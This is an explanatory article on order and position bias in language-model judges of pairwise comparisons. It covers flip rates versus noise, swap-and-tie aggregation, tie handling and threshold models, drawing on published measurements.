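# Correcting order effects in language-model judges by swapping, averaging and calibration

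## What an order effect in a language-model judge is

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades what other language models write. Developers use one when a task has no single correct answer that a program could check, such as drafting a travel post or explaining inflation to a beginner. People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using strong models instead and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". Many public leaderboards now depend on it.

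A language-model judge most often sees two answers together and picks the better one. An order effect is any change in the judge's verdict, score or probability caused by the order of the answers. The usual corrections require extra calls to the judge, a different test layout, or both. The effects they can remove depend on the kind of inconsistency the judge has, and people often use the word "bias" for several kinds at once.

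### From prompt to win rate

A pairwise judge reads a question and two answers and returns one of three verdicts: first, second or tie. Its prompt is a template. In Zheng and colleagues' version, the instructions come first, followed by the user's question, one answer labelled "Assistant A" and the other labelled "Assistant B". The model must weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short comparison, and end with a fixed code for A, B or tie, which a script reads. The two places for answers are called slots. Swapping a pair means putting each answer in the other slot and changing nothing else, so the labels stay with their slots. With some other templates, the model instead scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the higher score decides the verdict.

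A win rate summarizes a judge's verdicts over a whole test set. The usual convention, which *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) also follows, is to count a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, and take the mean. A system with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses then has a win rate of 60%. Excluding the ties raises it to 62.5%, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

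Many leaderboards compare every candidate with one fixed reference model. In Ayyagari's main runs, the reference answer always came first and the candidate's answer second. With this order, a judge that favours the first slot lowers every candidate's win rate, and the win rates alone don't distinguish this bias from real weakness in the candidates.

### Position bias, flips and noise

Position bias is a net tendency, over many pairs, to favour the first or the second slot. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure it by judging every pair in both orders and calculating how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers swap places. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists "conflict rate" as another name for the flip rate and "position consistency" as a name for its complement.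 Random inconsistency, or noise, is disagreement between two calls with the same prompt.

A judge that always picks the first slot has no noise, but its verdict changes on every swap, so its flip rate is 100%. Its position bias is 0.5, the largest value possible, because the first slot wins every comparison instead of the half it would win with an even-handed judge.

A judge that picks answer x 80% of the time, wherever x appears, has no position bias. Two calls will still disagree when one picks x and the other picks its rival, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Someone who ran the judge on each pair once in each order would record a flip rate of 32% and might well mistake it for an order effect, even though two calls in the same order would disagree just as often.

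The general case takes two lines of algebra. Leave ties aside and treat the calls as independent. Let a be the probability that the judge picks x when x comes first, and b the probability when x comes second. Then

- disagreement between the two orders = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)
- average disagreement between two calls in the same order = a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

and the first minus the second is exactly (a − b)². A flip rate is therefore evidence of an order effect only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement among repeated calls in the same order. The square also makes moderate effects hard to see. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the first slot wins 60% of the time, a position bias of 0.10, which is the line above which Norman and colleagues call the bias severe. The flip rate is 34%, though, and noise alone would have produced 30%.

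A judge's verdicts can change between identical runs even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make output repeatable, so the noise baseline is not zero. Ayyagari sent identical prompts to four judges ten times and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the judge and the benchmark. A smaller trial in the same study ran 80 prompts ten times in each order, with two judges. One judge's same-order disagreement was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same system won overall in every run. Ayyagari takes this to rule out position bias for that pair of systems, but the similar noise figures don't support that conclusion, because a judge that always picks the first slot would have zero noise in both orders. The consistent winner does show that any bias was too weak to outweigh the gap between the two systems, a model and a lighter one from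 the same family. Ayyagari grants that there might still be an effect for pairs closer in quality.

Published "flip rates" do not all measure the same thing. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 tasks and reported a mean flip rate of 13.6%. The order of the answers varied at random across the 50 trials, so this figure mixes noise with order effects. Yagubyan also defines the flip rate as the share of trials that disagree with the majority verdict, so the 80% judge above would score 20%, not 32%.

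A judge can be highly repeatable and still have order effects. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a near-perfect test-retest score of 0.992 but also a position bias of 0.192, the largest among their 21 judges. It picked the answer in one slot about 69% of the time.

Finally, a judge can have order effects on many pairs but little position bias overall if it favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorts swap failures on a set of text summaries by direction. Of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 142 failures, 38 favoured the first slot, 68 favoured the second, and 36 fitted neither pattern. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 failures, 794 favoured the second slot and only one favoured the first. A net figure for position bias therefore describes Claude Haiku 4.5 well but DeepSeek-V4-Flash poorly.

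### The studies of 2023

Two studies of 2023 set the problem. Their numbers are history, since the judges they tested are long out of date. (In the 2026 measurements of Norman and colleagues the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' study.)

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used 80 questions and the answers of three systems: ChatGPT; Vicuna-13B, an open model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared; and Alpaca-13B, a clearly weaker open model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each judged every pair once in each order.

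| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna's win rate in first slot | Vicuna's win rate in second slot | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

With ChatGPT as judge, changing Vicuna's slot moved its win rate by 80 points, turning it from a clear loser into a clear winner. ChatGPT favored the second slot and GPT-4 the first. The study made only one call per order, so it could not separate noise from order effects for individual pairs, but noise unrelated to order could not move a win rate by 80 points. The effect is less clear with GPT-4 as judge. Against ChatGPT, Vicuna's win rate moved by 27.5 points while 46.3% of verdicts changed, so many of the changes either cancelled out or involved ties. In the last row, four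 of 80 verdicts changed and the win rate stayed the same.

Zheng and colleagues built a harder test from pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, which they produced by calling GPT-3.5 twice on each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench. Three judges compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 returned the same result both times on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent judgments favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs and the second on none.

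Part of Claude-v1's order effect evidently came from a bias towards the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was towards the second slot. The same change barely affected GPT-4, whose consistency rose from 65.0% to 66.2%.

In one example of a flip, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. Both answers were competent lists of much the same advice. GPT-4 chose whichever list came first, and both times it explained that the winner was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

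Asking the judge to ignore order did not prevent order effects. The template that Wang and colleagues used already told the model not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement, and the flip rates in the table were measured with that instruction in place. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt carried a similar warning. They also tried a shorter prompt that omitted both the warning and the request to explain first. GPT-4's consistency fell only from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80, while GPT-3.5's fell from 46.2% to 38.8%.

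### Why close pairs flip most

GPT-4's flip rate in the table falls from 46.3% to 5.0% when the opponent changes from ChatGPT to the weaker Alpaca. Wang and colleagues grouped the pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores and found that flips were concentrated where the gap was at most 1 point on the ten-point scale. GPT-4's verdicts were fairly stable where the gap was 3 or more. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was more consistent when the two systems differed more in quality. Its consistency was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1, 73.8% for GPT-3.5 against Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% for GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training.

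We can explain order effects by supposing that the judge adds a fixed bonus to the score of whichever answer comes first. If the answers differ in quality by more than the bonus, the better one wins in both orders. If they differ by less, whichever answer comes first wins, so swapping them changes the verdict.

The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because Wang and colleagues sorted by the judge's own scores, which shift with order. Noise also causes more flips on close calls, so a concentration of flips there does not by itself show that the judge prefers one slot. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) later used a measure of quality from outside the judge. It had a language model compare pairs of research papers, then related the model's consistency under swapping to the gap between the papers' review scores. Wider gaps went with more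 consistent verdicts, though the link was weak, if statistically significant.

If the pattern holds even roughly, order effects matter least when one system is much stronger than the other and most when the two are close in quality. People usually run benchmarks to decide between systems that are close.

### Agreement with people, and kappa

A consistent judge can still be wrong, so studies also report human agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. This share depends greatly on how ties are treated. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of first-turn votes when ties were included and verdicts that changed with the order were counted as ties. Agreement was 85% when the only votes counted were those where both GPT-4 and the expert chose a winner. Random verdicts would have agreed 33% of the time in the first case and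 50% in the second.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts, without any correction, with the majority label of three human annotators, ties included. Agreement was 44.4% and kappa was only 0.06, which implies chance agreement of about 41%. GPT-4 reached 52.7% and 0.24. The individual annotators averaged 71.7% and 0.54, though each annotator's own label counted toward the majority.

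Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only when they cover the same pairs. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, and attribute the difference to chance agreement. But at their assumed chance rate of one third, raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie. If their kappa includes those pairs, as seems likely, much of the gap comes from ties rather than chance.

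*mimeo* (2026), a study of skills for AI agents, points out that 50% is the wrong baseline for consistency under swapping when a judge may call a tie, because the rate expected by chance depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. For example, a judge that says "tie" at random 90% of the time and splits its other verdicts evenly between the two answers will agree with itself on 81.5% of swapped pairs.

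## How large order effects are in current judges

Most judges released in 2025 and 2026 have only a small net tendency to favour one slot. Yet swapping the answers still changes about one verdict in ten on an ordinary question set, and between a quarter and a half of verdicts when the answers are close in quality. Some of these changes are noise. Studies disagree about how serious the rest are, mainly because they use different answer pairs and different measures.

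### Position bias on MT-Bench

The broadest measurements come from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0 in March and April 2026. Each judge compared 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. The newest judge dates from March 2026, so the results don't cover later models.

Position bias, measured as how far the first slot's share of wins was from 0.5, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The median was 0.045. Only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) exceeded 0.10.

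A judge's size and age are poor predictors of its bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least biased judge. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, about six times that of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (0.013). Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built to reason before answering would stay below 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.038), but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) did not. But all three ran with their reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum, so these results don't show how they would judge with full reasoning.

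The bias figures also have a problem. Suppose a judge must always pick a winner. If it picks the same answer in both orders, each slot gets one win and the pair adds nothing to the bias. If its verdict flips, one slot gets both wins. The bias can therefore be at most half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench was 18.9%, which would limit its bias to 0.095, but the published figure is twice that. The published bias exceeds this limit for nine of the 17 judges with both measurements.

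Ties may be the reason. Norman and colleagues let judges call a tie but don't explain how they count ties when calculating bias. If a tie counts as a comparison the first slot didn't win, an unbiased judge that calls ties 20% of the time would pick the first slot in 40% of comparisons and appear to have a bias of 0.10. In that case, several of the published biases are too large, and so is the estimate that Qwen 3 8B picked one slot 69% of the time. The flip rates don't have this problem, so they are the safer measure.

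### Judges that repeat themselves and still flip

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same items, which makes it possible to separate order effects from noise. Their test-retest score measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are across runs. The disagreement between repeats in the table below is 1 minus this score.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Disagreement between repeats, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
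|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% |
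| Mean of 17 judges | 0.052 | 9.9% | 5.6% | 17.3% |

(The paper's appendix describes the test-retest score as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. If that is right, the true disagreement between repeats is somewhat lower than in the table, but the paper's other repeatability figures fit plain agreement better.)

Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 have almost the same flip rate, but order causes a much larger share of Qwen 3 8B's flips. Two identical calls to Minimax M2.7 disagree about 11% of the time, so order accounts for only about 7 points of its 18% flip rate. Identical calls to Qwen 3 8B almost never disagree, so order accounts for nearly all of its flips. Asking the same question several times and taking the majority would therefore make Minimax M2.7's verdicts steadier, but Qwen 3 8B would return the same order-dependent verdict each time.

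Norman and colleagues call this combination of high repeatability and strong position bias the "consistency-bias paradox". Repeatable judges are not always biased, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third most repeatable of the 17 judges and had the lowest flip rate on MT-Bench. A test-retest score does not measure order effects, so a developer who reports only that score could easily pick Qwen 3 8B as the most reliable judge in the group.

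Claude Opus 4.6's flip rate is no higher than its disagreement between repeats, so these data show no sign of an order effect for that judge. On average across the 17 judges, noise could account for more than half of the flips on MT-Bench.

### Hard pairs and close pairs

JudgeBench, the other benchmark in the table, contains 350 pairs from areas such as mathematics and coding, labeled by which answer is objectively correct. Thirteen of the 17 judges flipped more often on it than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate tripled, from 12.7% to 38.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose even more steeply. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%.

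Differences in accuracy may explain why the judges diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correct label on about 96% of JudgeBench items, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B agreed on about two thirds, where guessing would get half. How close a pair is depends on the judge as well as on the answers. A right and a wrong answer are far apart for a judge that can work out the solution, but they may seem equally plausible to one that can't, making order more likely to affect its choice.

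In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how close the answers were in quality. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions, giving 15 pairs per question. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Thirteen judges compared every pair once in each order.

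| Judge | Inconsistent on the easy set | Inconsistent on the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Every judge was much less consistent on the hard set. This does not seem to depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash's writing style. When Feng and colleagues had a Qwen model write the answers instead, the result for the one judge they retested changed only from 38.8% to 38.6%. The results by subject also fit the pattern on JudgeBench. Within the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro was most consistent on mathematics (19.3% inconsistent), while Llama-3.1-8B was least consistent there (65.3%).

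These inconsistency rates are not directly comparable with position bias. Feng and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent even if the judge only switches between picking a winner and calling a tie. They also used the models' default temperature, which makes their figures noisier than measurements at temperature 0. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in a net bias but still add to an inconsistency rate, so Gemini 2.5 Pro can have almost no position bias in Norman and colleagues' study and still be inconsistent on a quarter of close pairs.

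Before their main experiment, Feng and colleagues tested three small models on 1,120 pairs. Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The researchers present all three rates as evidence of position bias, but only Llama3-8B's rate is high enough to establish it. A judge with no order effect, choosing at random among three verdicts, would disagree with itself at most two thirds of the time. Llama3-8B exceeds that limit, so order must have influenced its verdicts. The other two rates are below the limit, and with one call per order, noise could in principle have produced them.

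People are inconsistent on these pairs too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge a sample of 50 questions and found inconsistency of 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent on both sets, but the comparison favours the model because a different student judged each order, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between students.

### Why identical answers are a weak test

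Soumik (2026) got a very different result in *Judging the Judges*, measuring a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and calling it negligible. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each saw 50 pairs in which the two answers were identical, and could call a tie. The test looks very clean, because any preference would have to come from the answers' positions.

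Soumik subtracts the second slot's share of verdicts from the first slot's, while Norman and colleagues measure how far the first slot's share is from one half, counting a tie as half a win. Soumik's scores are therefore twice as large for the same verdicts. With 50 pairs, a Soumik score of 0.04 means that one slot won two more comparisons than the other, and it corresponds to 0.02 on Norman and colleagues' scale.

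The larger difficulty is that a tie option can hide the bias. Suppose again that the judge gives the first answer a fixed bonus, here 0.5 points, and that it calls a tie whenever the final scores are less than 1 point apart. Two identical answers end up 0.5 points apart, so the judge calls a tie in both orders and its measured bias is zero. Now suppose that one answer is better by 0.8 points. It wins by 1.3 points when it comes first, but leads by only 0.3 points when it comes second, so the judge calls a tie. Identical answers would reveal the bonus only if it were at least 1 point. A language model may also notice that the texts match and call a tie without judging their quality.

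Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on real pairs, including all five of Soumik's. The two studies' results agree for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which had biases of 0.002 and 0.008 on MT-Bench. They disagree for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which changed 12.2% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped but only about 1% when the same call was repeated. Soumik's own literature review mentions JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges always chose "A" in pairwise tasks. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that position bias no longer matters.

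Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, ran both kinds of test on the same judges. Given identical answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash in all 400. They then used pairs with the same content in which one answer also displayed source titles, citation markers or similar signs of evidence. Order affected both judges' verdicts on these pairs. The paper doesn't give the size of these two order effects but describes them as the largest in its audit of three commercial judges. The third judge, GPT-5.5, chose the cited answer 2.7 percentage points more often in one order than in the other.

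Zhao and colleagues conclude that position bias in these judges appears only when citations are present. Their control can't show that citations are necessary, because any other difference between the answers might have produced the same effect. The reported win rates fit a slot bonus and a tie margin quite well. On one set of these pairs, built from general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 86% of the time, a preference strong enough that a small bonus for one slot would rarely change the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time and called nearly all the other comparisons ties. Many of their verdicts were probably near the border between a win and a tie, where even a small bonus can change the result.

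A test for order effects should therefore use pairs of answers that differ in wording but are close in quality. Testing with identical answers can reveal a very large bias, but finding no bias that way is only weak evidence that the judge has none.

### The same judge on different tasks

Order effects also vary with the task, even for the same judge. *BayesJudge* estimated position bias for three judges that compared summaries of news articles at temperature 0. All three favoured the second slot. Leaving ties aside, the estimates imply that the second of two equally good summaries would win about 55% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 76% with GPT-4o-mini and 99% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

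The percentages published alongside these estimates give the second slot's share of only those pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, leaving out ties. That share is 48% of 142 pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 83% of 329 for GPT-4o-mini and 87% of 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The study's summary data appear to contain 1,000 pairs. If the counts cover all of them, the second slot won in both orders on about 7% of pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 27% with GPT-4o-mini and 79% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 would then favor the second slot in both orders about three times as often as GPT-4o-mini, although their published percentages are almost equal.

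Claude Haiku 4.5's order effects look ordinary on MT-Bench, where Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.041 and a flip rate of 12.3%. Its flip rate on the summaries was roughly 90%. The two studies used different prompts and material, so it isn't clear which caused the difference. Summaries of the same article may be harder to tell apart than answers from different chatbots.

The direction of a judge's bias may also change from one task to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot on the summaries by 273 pairs to 27. On Yagubyan's 29 tasks, it appeared to favour the first, with "A" winning the majority of repeated trials on 21 of them. The second result is weaker evidence, because Yagubyan's definition leaves some doubt about whether "A" always means the first slot or sometimes means a particular model's answer. Still, a developer who corrected for a bias towards the second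 slot could increase the bias on a task where the same judge favours the first. It is safer to measure the judge in both orders, with the prompt and the kind of answers it will be used on.

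## Judging both orders and counting disagreement as a tie

A judge that sees every pair in both orders gives two verdicts per pair, but calculating a win rate requires one result. The usual solution is the swap-and-tie rule, which keeps the verdict if the two agree and records a tie if they don't. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties, so its bias can no longer help either system. The rule also records ties for some pairs in which one answer is better, and readers can easily mistake these ties for evidence that the answers were equally good.

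### The rule step by step

Zheng and colleagues described the rule in 2023 as the conservative way to deal with position bias. (They also suggested assigning the slots at random, which relies on having a large number of pairs.) For two answers x and y, the rule has four steps:

1. Put x in the slot labelled "Assistant A" and y in the slot labelled "Assistant B", and record the judge's verdict.
2. Swap the answers, change nothing else, and record the verdict from a second call.
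3. Translate both verdicts from slots back into answers. "A" means x in the first call but y in the second. A tie remains a tie.
4. If the same answer won both calls, declare it the winner. Otherwise, record a tie.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a consistent judge gives a different letter each time. If it prefers x in both orders, it replies "A" and then "B". A script that skipped the translation would count this as a disagreement. It would also count "A" followed by "A" as a win for x, even though the judge chose whichever answer came first both times.

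*PandaLM* (2023), which introduced an early fine-tuned judge, applied the same rule to its own model and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) still uses the rule to compare two dialogue systems, which takes 1,000 judge calls for 500 test items. In Soumik's 2026 tests, the rule slightly raised five judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench but lowered it on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is clearly better.

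### Nine possible outcomes

Each call can return x, y or a tie, so there are nine combinations. The table gives the verdicts after translation.

| x in first slot | y in first slot | Swap-and-tie rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | x wins | x wins |
| y | y | y wins | y wins |
| tie | tie | tie | tie |
| x | tie | tie | x wins |
| tie | x | tie | x wins |
| y | tie | tie | y wins |
| tie | y | tie | y wins |
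| x | y | tie (first slot won twice) | tie |
| y | x | tie (second slot won twice) | tie |

Only the last two rows are outright contradictions. In four others, the judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other. Zheng and colleagues count these four as ties because their rule requires an answer to win in both orders. The lenient rule gives the win to the answer that won once and tied once.

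The choice between the two rules can greatly change the number of ties. A judge that picks at random among the three verdicts would, on average, produce ties on seven pairs in nine under the swap-and-tie rule, but on only three in nine under the lenient one. Readers can therefore learn little from a tie rate unless they know which rule the study used.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) uses the lenient rule, with a further change. Every pair in the benchmark has one correct and one incorrect answer, so a tie can't be the right verdict. A judge is scored as correct if it picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Contradictions and double ties count as errors, because they suggest the judge is guessing or can't tell the answers apart.

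This scoring penalizes order effects heavily. A judge that always picks the first slot scores 0%, even though half its individual verdicts are correct. A judge that never declares a tie and guesses independently on each call scores 25%. If it instead guesses once per pair and keeps that answer after the swap, it scores 50%. A JudgeBench score below 50% therefore doesn't mean the judge tends to prefer wrong answers.

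*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, also counts a slight preference in one order and a tie in the other as a win. The study lists this lenient rule as one possible reason its outcomes changed so often between runs. But counting such pairs as ties lowered the rate of change only to 19.3%, so the rule was not the main cause.

Another option is to drop tied pairs. *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models* (2024) does this by dividing each system's wins by the number of pairs that did not end in a tie. This can change the win rate a lot. In one comparison in *PandaLM*, a tuned version of the LLaMA-7B model had 45 wins, 26 losses and 99 ties against another version. Its win rate is 55.6% if each tie counts as half a win for both systems, but 63.4% if the ties are dropped.

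Counting ties as half points and dropping ties always give the same answer about which of two systems is ahead, but they can rank systems differently when several are compared with the same opponent. A third model with 95 wins, 65 losses and 10 ties against that opponent would rank above the tuned LLaMA-7B with half points (58.8% to 55.6%) but below it with ties dropped (59.4% to 63.4%).

Giving each system half a point has the same effect on a win rate as recording a tie, because a tie usually counts as half a win. The two differ on a benchmark with known correct answers, where a judge normally scores nothing for a tie but would average half a point by tossing a coin. Averaging the two verdicts also gives an answer three quarters of a point when it wins in one order and ties in the other.

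A third call can also settle a contradiction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), which introduced LLMBar, shows the judge both of its earlier explanations, framed as a debate between two assistants, and asks it to choose an answer. This gives a winner on every pair, but the new prompt also has to put one answer first, so the third call could easily have its own order effect. It is also used only on pairs where the judge has already been inconsistent.

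### A threshold model

We can use the fixed bonus from the discussion of close pairs to work out which pairs become ties. Let d be the judged advantage of x over y, which is how many points higher the judge would rate x than y if order had no influence. Let b be the bonus for the answer in the first slot. We assume for now that the judge has no noise and never calls a tie itself.

When x comes first, its lead is d + b, so x wins if d is greater than −b. When x comes second, its lead is d − b, so x wins only if d is greater than b. Combining the two verdicts gives

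- x wins if d > b
- y wins if d < −b
- a tie if d is between −b and b

Suppose that d is spread evenly from −2 to 2 over the test set and that b = 0.5. Pairs with d between −0.5 and 0.5 are then ties, and they make up a quarter of the total. Each answer wins 37.5% of the time, so x's win rate with half points for ties is 50%, as it should be for two equally good systems. Judging in only one order would have given x a win rate of 62.5% if it came first and 37.5% if it came second.

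You can apply this rule without knowing which slot the judge favours. If the bonus goes to the second slot, the ties cover the same range, and the size and direction of the bonus can vary from pair to pair. This is an advantage over subtracting a fixed correction.

However, the same bonus creates more ties when the systems are closer. Half the pairs become ties if d runs only from −1 to 1, and all of them do if it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The model fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's verdicts changed far more often for systems of similar quality.

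The half points don't always restore the right win rate either. They do here because the judge slightly prefers x in half of the tied pairs and y in the other half. If x were better by 0.3 points on every pair, every pair would be a tie, and x's win rate would be 50% even though it always had the better answer.

The model also shows how the rule affects accuracy. Suppose a verdict is right when it matches the judge's own preference d, which again runs from −2 to 2. Judging in one order gives the wrong verdict for 12.5% of pairs. Judging in both orders gives no wrong verdicts but makes 25% of pairs ties, half of which replace wrong verdicts and half right ones. The rule is worthwhile if a tie does less than half as much harm as a wrong verdict. If a tie does exactly half as much harm, the rule leaves average accuracy unchanged and only removes the advantage of the favoured slot.

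When a judge can call ties itself, the tie rate depends on the rule for combining the two orders. Suppose the judge calls a tie whenever the final scores are less than 1 point apart, with the same bonus of 0.5 and the same even spread from −2 to 2. Without the bonus, it would call a tie on half of all pairs. With the bonus, 75% of pairs are ties under the swap-and-tie rule and 25% under the lenient rule. The bonus can turn a win into a tie or a tie into a win, but it is too small to turn a loss into a win, so the two orders never pick opposite winners.

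This makes published tie rates hard to interpret. Soumik reports that under the swap-and-tie rule, Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate was 32.8% with a minimal prompt and 12.5% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Soumik concludes that the stronger prompt made the verdicts more consistent between orders. That may be right, but the judge may also have declared fewer ties itself. A count of all nine combinations of verdicts would show which change mattered more.

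### Does inconsistency mean equality?

The argument for treating a changed verdict as a tie has three premises:

1. The verdict changed because the order changed.
2. A judge whose verdict depends on order has no preference between the answers.
3. If the judge has no preference, the answers are equally good.

Noise can make the first premise false. The earlier judge picks x 80% of the time in either order, so under the swap-and-tie rule x wins 64% of the time and y wins 4%. The remaining 32% of results are ties caused by noise, not by order.

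*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same judge's flips can come mainly from noise or mainly from order, depending on the temperature. Identical calls to the open model Qwen3.6-27B disagreed about 35% of the time at temperature 1 but only 0.6% of the time at temperature 0. The part of the variation due to order was more than three times as large at temperature 0 (0.178, compared with 0.055 at temperature 1). Most flips at temperature 1 were therefore noise, while nearly all those at temperature 0 were order effects.

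The threshold model contradicts the second premise, because a judge can have a preference that is smaller than its slot bonus.

Feng, Meng and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer with probability 0.6 + δ in one order and 0.6 − δ in the other. Whatever the value of δ, it picks the correct answer on 60% of calls overall. For a single pair judged once in each order, the results at two values of δ are:

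| Result under the swap-and-tie rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins | 36% | 20% |
| Wrong answer wins | 16% | 0% |
| Tie | 48% | 80% |

The judge's average preference for the correct answer is the same in both columns, but the stronger order effect produces far more ties. A rise in ties therefore does not show that the judge finds the answers more alike.

Their experiments with Qwen3.6-27B used four votes per decision, with two wordings of the prompt and both orders for each, and the answer with the most votes won. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of decisions that split two to two rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. Over five sets of experiments, they collected 929 such splits at temperature 0. In 905 of them, the judge had picked whichever answer was shown first all four times.

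These even splits came from a judge that picked the same slot every time, not from hesitation. The count was made after the experiments, so it wasn't a planned test, but there is some experimental support. When the researchers added a sentence favouring the second slot to the prompt, the ties shifted towards that slot, as predicted, although an earlier intervention had failed to meet its criterion.

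The extra ties were also concentrated where the judge's preference was weak. Feng, Meng and colleagues measured that preference at temperature 1 as the difference between the probabilities of picking the right answer and the wrong one. Lowering the temperature increased ties by 36.8 percentage points where the difference was at most 0.25 in either direction, but by only 0.7 points where the judge preferred the right answer by more than 0.25. The threshold model would predict this if the slot bonus could outweigh weak preferences but not strong ones.

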